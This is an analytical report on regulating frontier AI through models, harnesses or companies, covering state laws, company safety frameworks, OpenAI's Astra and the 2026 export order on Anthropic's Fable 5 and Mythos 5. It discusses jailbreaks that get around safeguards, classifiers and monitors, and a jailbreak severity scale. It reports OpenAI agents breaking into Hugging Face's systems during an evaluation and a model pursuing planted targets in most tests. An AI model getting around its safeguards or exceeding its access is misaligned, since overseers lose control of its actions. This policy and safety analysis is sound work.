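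The developer must issue a new report only when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and it has done neither. But catastrophic risk includes foreseeable risk from making the model available for combination with other software, so the developer's assessments should account for harnesses that customers might build. The laws exclude harm from such a combination only if the model "did not materially contribute". That exclusion would be hard to use here because the model performs much of the task.

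The laws have no clear rule on retesting models. The developer must review its framework every year, but that review is not a new test of the model. The developer could learn of the 40% result and do nothing, unless its framework required a response. However, continuing to cite 20% as evidence of safety might be materially misleading. If someone used the harness in an attack that caused catastrophic harm, the developer would have to report the incident.

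The developer might also build the better harness itself and sell it as a product. All three laws let large developers set their own criteria for when a model is "substantially modified", so one company could publish a new assessment after the upgrade, another could decline to, and both could be complying. But a developer whose framework promises to retest after a major harness change must keep that promise. In New York, breaking that promise could cost the developer as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that.

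If the developer uses the harness only internally, its framework must still cover the risk. The state will receive a summary of any assessment the developer makes, but the law doesn't clearly require a new assessment for each new harness.

Under South Korea's law, the start-up's product is an AI system containing a model whose training compute passed the threshold. If the product also meets the minister's criteria, the start-up might have safety duties, though ZwillGen describes the duties as applying to developers of high-performance models. Any such duties would not result from the improved harness, because a product with the old harness would contain the same model. The minister could change that by writing criteria that depend on what a system can do.

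### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that legal duties depend on characteristics of the company. In their sample wording, a law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open the amount and how strict the duties should be, which could range from simple disclosure to the kind of close supervision applied to nuclear power plants.

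They compare AI developers to banks. A bank's products can suddenly become risky if its internal processes fail, which is one reason American law regulates many financial companies as companies. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI development resembles banking in that some of its dangers don't come from a particular model. For example, a spy might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor a company's agents.

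Their proposal would also remove the need to decide what counts as a new model. A covered developer would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any of its models or systems. Between reports, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capability substantially. Ball and Ramakrishnan explicitly include putting an existing model into a new system. If the large developer built the hospital-network harness, it would probably have to disclose the result even though the weights hadn't changed.

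Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a hybrid in which training a large enough model triggers duties that cover the company's wider activities, and they call it a possible intermediate step. California's SB 53 is already partly such a hybrid. Its rules on internal governance, security and internal use fit the description, but its release reports still depend on whether a model counts as new or substantially modified. A spending test would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, which California's heavier duties miss.

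One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat closely linked companies as one, for example in banking and labour law. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. Their reply is fairly convincing for the largest developers.

Their answer to the second objection, that the law would miss dangerous systems from smaller companies, is weaker. They accept that regulating the largest companies would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer for everyone else. They think the leading developers would still need a special regime, because the newest risks are likely to appear there first.

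Harnesses widen this gap. The law would not cover the start-up in the hospital example unless the start-up spent $1 billion, and AgentFlow's search for flaws in Chrome cost far less than that. The sample wording counts spending on activity intended "to develop or train" advanced models, so even a company that spent heavily on harnesses for other companies' models might argue that none of the money counted.

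Lawfare discusses a related idea that the US executive branch has been considering, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Critics worry that the industry would control it or that its rules would be stifling. Such a body could probably update its testing rules faster than a legislature, but if only frontier developers were members, its rules would again not apply to the start-up.

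## Capability thresholds in AI companies' own safety frameworks

The three American state laws let large developers set their own capability thresholds (the levels of ability at which extra precautions begin) and choose the tests for them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had voluntary frameworks built around such thresholds. Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold can account for a better harness. But the company has to decide whether to measure a model or a system, which harness to use, and what to do when someone builds a better one after release.

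### Anthropic's mixture of models, systems and deployments

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has four thresholds. Anthropic states all four in terms of "AI systems" but often seems to mean models. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons first mentions AI systems that can replace scarce human experts, then what a well-resourced team could accomplish "using the model". Such a team would have its own tools and programmers, so the threshold is most sensibly read as covering what the weights can do in a harness that a skilled team would build.

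The threshold for misaligned AI depends on how a system is deployed. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A company could move a model across this threshold by giving it access to the company's training code, and back by removing that access. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a system might tamper with the training of its successors.

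A model would cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Because cost is part of the definition, a harness that uses fewer tokens could help a model cross the threshold without making the model better at research. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause, which no test of a single model could establish.

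Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, so its policy doesn't prescribe a harness, a token budget or any fine-tuning. For weapons, the policy calls for a strong argument that people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either through a company's products or by stealing the weights. Filters can support the argument about products but not the one about theft, which at the higher thresholds must also cover weights that a thief has modified. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.

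Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Its policy doesn't list a new harness for an old model as a reason for a separate analysis. The next Risk Report would have to cover the old model again, but the policy doesn't clearly require Anthropic to repeat the tests in the new harness.

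### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind set the test conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies its thresholds to models. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even for a model it does not plan to release. A model's level therefore depends on its capabilities, and safeguards affect what OpenAI may do with it.

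Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, appears to be the latest published text, although OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Testers try to approximate the most that an attacker could get out of the model. They use a version that rarely refuses, the best available harnesses, and fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because harnesses keep improving. The framework also applies to agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier, and to significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model. This comes closer than Anthropic's policy to treating a new harness as a reason to retest, at least when OpenAI builds it.

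Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also applies its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, to models, judged without additional mitigations. The company relies on early-warning evaluations, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes adding broader assessments of a model's capabilities and explicit decisions about whether the risk is acceptable.

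In the framework's first version, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat the early-warning tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra compute, so tripling both the compute and the efficiency of the methods is a ninefold increase. The February 2025 version omitted these numbers but added that testers should try to give the model a suitable harness, so that the tests would also reflect the systems people were likely to build.

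The current version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 3.1, adds Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the new levels but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The objection matters most where a framework gives no numbers, because the company's own staff then decide what counts as too close to a threshold.

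### Why a threshold needs a margin

Suppose a company tests a model as thoroughly as it can and finds it just below a dangerous level. Six months after release, customers may have better harnesses and cheaper tokens, and the same weights could cross the threshold. The company can add safeguards if it sells access through an API, but it can't take back weights it has published. A safety margin triggers precautions at a lower score, which leaves room for some improvement before the model becomes dangerous.

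In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed measuring such improvements by the extra training compute that would have raised performance by the same amount. If a model with a new tool performs as well as a model trained with five times the compute and no tool, the tool has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. Most of the improvements they surveyed, which included tools, prompting methods and harnesses, had gains above 5, and some above 20.

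The figures come from published results on models that are now old. They also depend on which model gets the improvement. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code helped Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard but hurt Opus 4.1, so the switch would have a gain above 1 for Opus 4.5 and below 1 for Opus 4.1.

The unit is still convenient for margins, because Anthropic used to state its margin in effective compute. Its first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and a dangerous level. An invented example shows how a harness could use up a buffer of that size:

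- A company considers a model dangerous if it succeeds at 50% of a set of hacking tasks.
- Its new model succeeds at 24% in the best harness the company has.
- In this range, each doubling of effective compute adds 10 points.

The model is 26 points below the threshold. That is 2.6 doublings, or a factor of about 6, so the company has its sixfold margin and releases the model. Later, someone publishes a harness that raises the model's success rate by 36 points, to 60%. Claude Code added about as many points to Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard. That gain is 3.6 doublings, or a factor of about 12, which puts the model past the threshold by a factor of 2.

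A rule that required new tests only after more training would not apply to the new harness, because the model has not been trained further. In 2024 Anthropic called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after training. The second condition could apply to the harness, but possibly months after attackers had started using it.

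The margin also has to cover training between tests. If the company in the example trains a successor with four times the effective compute before it tests again, the extra compute alone would raise the score in the old harness by 20 points, to 44%. A new harness that added 6 points would then bring the successor to the threshold.

Some of the apparent need for a margin comes from poor elicitation. Claude Code already existed when HAL tested Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, so a company could have found the higher score by trying more harnesses. Better testing can reduce that part of the margin, but it can't cover harnesses that don't exist yet.

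With a large margin, the company would also restrict many models that never become dangerous. To allow for a twentyfold gain, it would need a margin of about 43 points, so its precautions would begin at a success rate of 7%.

### What replaced the sixfold buffer

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because, it said, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence. Its new rules called for elicitation that matched the efforts of likely adversaries, and for informal estimates of how further training and research would change the results.

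The old buffer had also been hard to apply. In a review published with the new policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish a sixfold buffer. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought these tests were unlikely to have badly underestimated its models.

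The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model with its existing protections if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Version 3.4 doesn't give a numerical margin either. Dropping the earlier figure was reasonable because nobody could measure it, but outsiders can no longer check whether the company has kept to its margin.

Companies can still be cautious when a threshold has no number if they act before they are sure that a model has crossed it. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and the judgement had become more subjective than it liked. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more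 capable than Opus 4.5. OpenAI was similarly cautious with Astra.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

The first public warning came on 7 August, when OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI strengthened its protections while it gathered more evidence, and designated Astra Critical on 1 September.

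OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical. The first is that the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human intervention. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI says Astra meets the threshold "with the right tools and access", which is a claim about what the weights can do given a suitable harness. OpenAI describes the targets it used but not the harness.

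Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far fewer output tokens, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox to run commands on the computer. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

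The published benchmark results are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, which is meant for defensive security work and is less restricted than the public version. Using these results makes sense for a classification, because the public version's refusals and filters would have hidden some of Astra's ability.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI released Astra two days after the designation. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, but that exploit creation was blocked. OpenAI justified the release by arguing that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. This is a judgement about the system, whereas the Critical designation is about the model, although some of the safeguards are in the model's weights.

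One way to separate the parts is to consider what a thief would have after copying the weights.

| Part of the decision | Where it is | What a thief would have |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at finding and exploiting flaws | In the weights, though using it takes a harness | The skill, once the thief adds a harness |
| Trained refusals | In the weights | The refusals, until the thief trains them away or gets around them |
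| Stricter refusals for high-risk accounts | Trained into the weights, but dependent on OpenAI's assessment of the account | The trained behaviour, but not OpenAI's account checks |
| Classifiers and monitors that can stop a task | In software around the model | Nothing |
| Limits on who gets advanced cyber access | In OpenAI's service | No limits |

On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made twenty would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). If a separate classifier blocked a hypothetical 99% of the attempts that got past the model, that chance would fall below 2%. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI doesn't rely on the model's refusals alone.

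OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates some of these layers. Its jailbreak tests use the model without the production safeguards, while its tests of behaviour towards users under 18 include the protections for that age group. The jailbreak results would help someone assess the danger of stolen weights, and the under-18 results are closer to what a teenager using ChatGPT would see.

The name "GPT-6 Astra" covers both the public version and the one with Daybreak Blue access, so the claim "Astra refuses to write exploits" is roughly true of the public version but false of the other. OpenAI calls them different configurations, which suggests they use the same weights, though it doesn't say so directly.

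Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the restrictions will also prevent some legitimate work by companies and government agencies to fix vulnerabilities. Daybreak Blue is meant to reduce this effect by changing who can use the capability, without removing it from the model.

### Safeguards inside the company

Refusing customers' requests does not reduce the risk that Astra itself takes harmful actions while OpenAI's staff train or use it. Because the Critical level applies during development, OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints, tightened access to them and monitored every internal use that involved tools. The monitors can alert staff, who can stop the work. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it.

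OpenAI ran one such test after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation in July. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The test measured the models' tendencies, so its result isn't evidence against Astra's Critical designation, which is about capability. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

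OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November account of its procedures, describes evaluating models and safeguards together at each stage, from research to public release. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes with no internet access. As the model gets wider access, alignment and system-level controls become more important. The same weights can therefore be acceptable in a sandbox but not on an employee's computer.

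### New harnesses after the release

OpenAI kept building new systems around Astra. In late September it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model, to the Astra system card. So a new system can lead to new safety documentation even when it uses an existing model.

A better harness can't move Astra to a higher cyber level, because Critical is the highest. It could still make the safeguards inadequate, for example by automating a jailbreak, as AISI's experts did with GPT-5.5. OpenAI would then have to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access further.

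OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. If a better harness later let Sol meet either of the Critical conditions, OpenAI would need Critical-level safeguards for a model it had released with High-level safeguards.

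## The 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When a company finds that its safeguards are weaker than it thought, its own framework largely lets it decide how to respond. But in June 2026 the US government intervened, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either product without a licence, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The two products run the same weights with different safeguards, so it is hard to say whether the government was controlling a model or a system.

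### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on both products, describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. It released Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, only to a small number of vetted partners, starting with the Project Glasswing members who already had Mythos Preview.

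Most of the difference comes from Fable 5's classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for certain kinds of request. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities by distillation, and work on building frontier AI models. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the app tells the user. The API blocks a flagged request unless the developer has arranged for another model to answer it.

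Fable 5 is a system that can contain two large models, and the question determines which one answers. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of early sessions involved no fallback to Opus 4.8, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. On hacking tasks, Mythos 5 scores well ahead of Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 answers those requests. When Anthropic set Fable 5 to block such requests with no fallback, it made no progress on the tasks, though nobody in that test tried to get past the safeguards.

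Even the configurations that Anthropic announced outnumber the two names. Anthropic also planned to give some biology researchers a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards still on. The launch announcement calls this version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another.

### What Anthropic found with the safeguards off

For the system card, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 to assess the model's underlying capabilities and Fable 5 to assess what the public would get. The chemical and biological findings are about the model without safeguards.

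Anthropic's policy has two thresholds in this area. CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 covers models that can replace scarce experts in making novel weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It concludes that the model falls short of CB-2, but says this judgement is much less clear than for earlier models. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers.

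The strongest piece of evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise about protecting a crop from an imaginary disease. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to write a plan using Mythos 5. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Anthropic weighed this result against the model's lack of original ideas and its poor strategic judgement.

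Testers also complained that the model invented citations and forgot instructions during long sessions. Anthropic expects that better harnesses and prompts could reduce both problems, so the finding depends partly on the harness, even though it is stated as a finding about the model. But other weaknesses counted more in the decision, and a better harness wouldn't necessarily take the model over the threshold.

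For the expert red-teaming, the automated CB-1 tests and the trials of how much the model helps people, Anthropic used an earlier snapshot with its harmlessness safeguards removed, rather than Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It did not directly compare this snapshot with the final Mythos 5, but expects their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. That is plausible, and the card is unusually open about it.

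Fable 5's classifiers don't protect against theft. Anthropic thinks a determined, highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of getting the unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic received the export order on Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm Eastern time, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* points out that ten days earlier President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for vetting advanced models before release.

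Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the central requirement, that Anthropic get an individual licence before any "export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)" of the Mythos or Fable models to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere. This included "deemed exports", meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

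The letter did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both products for all customers the same day because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but gave no exemption for Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both products on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how each would become available again.

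| | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | 26 June for selected partners, 30 June in general | 30 June |
| First users after the shutdown | A set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure | Users worldwide, from 1 July |
| Announced change to safeguards | None | A new cyber classifier |
| Remaining limits | Anthropic was still working with the government on access for other partners, in the US and abroad | Many subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it for a week, and then had to pay by use |

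### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which reportedly triggered the order. Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that the administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Little else is public about the government's side, and most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic.

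Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects to both the evidence and the procedure. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and it says other public models already offered the same level of capability. It argues that no company can make a model completely resistant to the kind of attack at issue, so applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

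In the following two weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in the Amazon report. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could produce the same results. If so, an attacker could have got the report's results from other models. The finding does less to address the worry that the same method might have worked on harder tasks, which depends on what the researchers tried. Anthropic also doesn't say what harness the other models ran in or how much help they had. Fort's tests of small models showed how much that help matters.

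### Weights, a service or a configuration

Customers never had the weights of either product. Someone in Toronto who used Fable 5 sent text to a server and got text back. A control on the weights alone would have let that customer keep using it. But in his letter, Lutnick treated remote access as a release of the model, so in practice the order controlled a service.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown and published on Mondaq, describes this as a sharp break with the past. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Many companies still rely on those opinions. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, and would be largely unnecessary if the department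 already had that power.

The lawyers also doubt that an AI model fits the legal definition of technology, which is information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter doesn't identify such an item. One of the letter's two legal grounds is a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking ability gives concern about such users a factual basis, but they know of no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory powers.

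The order's coverage of both products makes more sense if the government was worried about the weights they share than if it was worried about Fable 5's configuration. Mythos 5's approved users already had the cyber safeguards lifted, so a way around those safeguards gave them nothing new. But from 26 to 30 June, selected partners could use Mythos 5, the configuration with fewer safeguards, while nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5. The government evidently cared about who the users were as well as what the model could do.

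Restricting access by nationality was also a poor match for the problem, because a way around the safeguards works just as well for an American. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have obeyed the letter and still left the workaround available to every US citizen. Anthropic shut the products down, which made the workaround unavailable to everyone.

The order also affected companies that had built their own systems on Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's analysis, warned that a company could be responsible for an export if one of its internal tools passed a foreign employee's request to either model. It advised companies to check their routing and fallback settings and the names of the models they used. The order did not cover the companies' harnesses, which they could connect to Opus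 4.8 or another company's model.

### The earlier rule on weights

The US Commerce Department had already extended export controls to model weights through the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. The rule and the June 2026 order would have covered quite different acts.

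| Act | January 2025 rule | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the Fable 5 weights to a server abroad | Could need a licence | Needs a licence |
| A customer in Toronto uses Fable 5 through the API | Not covered, on the department's earlier view of remote access | Needs a licence |
| A Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office uses Fable 5 in the app | Not covered, on the same view | Needs a licence |
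| A customer in Toronto uses Opus 4.8 through the API | Not covered, on the same view | Not covered |
| A company sends a harness abroad without a model | Not covered | Not covered |

A rule on weights covers the case where safeguards help least, when someone else holds a copy of the model. It does not cover an attacker who gets past the safeguards of a hosted product. The June order covered the hosted product, but it also cut off a very large number of ordinary users. Neither approach prevents theft of the weights, because a thief won't apply for a licence.

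Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish the technical parameters of models that concern it. That would give other developers some warning, and the control wouldn't depend on product names, which change quickly. By 1 September Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again as two configurations of one model. If the parameters measured hacking ability, though, the department would have to decide whether to test with the safeguards on, since Fable 5 might then have passed and Mythos 5 failed.

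### What changed before the government lifted the order

Anthropic made the main technical change outside the model's weights, by training a better classifier to recognise the reported method. It says the classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards, it is harder to see why the department needed to act so abruptly, but this report has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's view.

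The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defending software. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained about blocked questions on basic biology and tighter limits on coding. It also notes that Anthropic extended subscribers' access to 12 July. For an evaluator, the product that returned on 1 July was a different system under the same name. A coding score from 10 June might not hold in July, because Opus 4.8 would be answering more of the requests.

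The classifier can't fully explain the government's decision, since Mythos 5 came off the control list the same day without a corresponding change. Anthropic's promises may have mattered as much. It agreed to give the government early access to its most advanced models with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to quickly report significant ways around its safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Approving a named product before it goes on sale is closer to licensing a system than to controlling the export of a model.

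### A scale for how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic argued that the dispute had been harder to settle because companies and governments had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with its Glasswing partners, that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four measures:

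- capability gain, or how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn of it

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

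Anthropic illustrates the first measure with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time would have scored highly, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output from the same model would score zero. Severity on this scale therefore depends on the public tools available as well as on the weights and the rest of the system, and it falls as those tools improve.

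If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is correct, the capability gain was zero and the finding behind the export order would be rated CJS-0. The rating depends heavily on capability gain, which is scored first. A jailbreak that researchers happen to demonstrate only on easy tasks could score zero before anyone has considered how broadly it works.

The comparison with public tools also has to hold the harness fixed. In the notation used earlier for benchmark scores, the gain is

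B(jailbroken model, H, b, t) − B(best public model, H, b, t)

with the same harness H, budget b and tasks t on both sides. The Next Web describes a test by the consultancy Booz Allen that shows how far a mismatch could distort the result. Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 13, which was 67 points behind Mythos, but it rivalled Mythos once Booz Allen added a harness built for attacks. Taking Sonnet 5's first score as the public baseline would make a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos's abilities look very serious. With the second score, the gain might be close to zero, unless Mythos also improved in the attack harness. The second baseline is only fair if attackers can get or build a similar harness, which is itself a judgement about their skill.

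Whoever applies the scale will have to make such judgements, and a developer has an interest in a low score. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, and his co-authors complain that developers contest the severity of reported jailbreaks and decide on their own when to fix them.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process for assessing reported jailbreaks. Its proposed measures include whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or throughout a long agentic task, so the assessment would directly include the harness. Officials would reproduce each reported attack, try it on other companies' models and match the response to the risk, from a simple fix to cutting off public access. In June, this process would have given the Commerce Department its own test results before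 it sent the letter.

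## Whether duties should attach to the model, the system or the company

The export order covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although the reported weakness was in cyber safeguards that Mythos 5's users didn't have. A better-targeted rule would have to specify in advance who must test what. Lawmakers could place the duty to test on the developer of the weights, on whoever builds or sells a system, or on the largest AI companies for everything they make.

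### The argument for duties on the model

The case for putting duties on a model's developer has four premises:

- An attacker needs the weights of a frontier model to do the most damage.
- Few companies can train such a model, so a regulator can supervise them all.
- Many companies build systems on each model, so one assessment of the model can serve them all.
- Nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them, so any check has to come before release.

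The first premise is well supported for now, since Mythos Preview wrote far more working exploits than Claude Opus 4.6. But AgentFlow found critical flaws in Chrome with a model that anyone can download, so restricting the strongest weights doesn't stop every serious attack. The second premise is true today, but it will become less true if analysts are right that over 200 models will pass 10²⁶ operations by 2030.

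The third premise is the weakest. A developer's test result is only a lower bound on what customers will get. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison in the AgentFlow paper in which publicly ranked harnesses running the same model solved from 20% to 80% of an 89-task benchmark. Companies that build on a model can start from the developer's assessment, but they can't treat it as an assessment of their own product.

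The fourth premise is the strongest, though it applies mainly to open-weight models. Anthropic could repair Fable 5's safeguards for every customer because it hosted the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

### The argument for duties on the system

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in March 2024 that developers and regulators were looking in the wrong place. Their essay, AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, is mainly about misuse, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

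1. Whether an output is harmful usually depends on what someone does with it.
2. The model usually can't see what that will be, and an attacker can keep it hidden.
3. A model that refuses everything an attacker might use will therefore refuse a great many harmless requests, and a more permissive model will sometimes help attackers.
4. So most defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

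Their main example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email about, say, an urgent deadline, with a link to click. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites are better defences, and they also work on phishing emails that people write. Disinformation is similar, because an attacker can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context later.

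Narayanan and Kapoor accept a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They first included sexual images made without consent, but changed their minds because a model can't detect whether the person pictured consented. A developer may still decide to refuse all sexual images, since the public would lose much less than if the model refused to write emails.

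The second premise has weakened since 2024 because agents now see more of the larger task they are part of. An agent breaking into a network has the target's address, its own commands and their results in its context. It still can't tell whether the owner hired the user to test the network, and an attacker can split the job so that no single call contains the whole plan. But the rest of the system can supply some of the missing context, as OpenAI's account checks do for Astra's stricter refusals.

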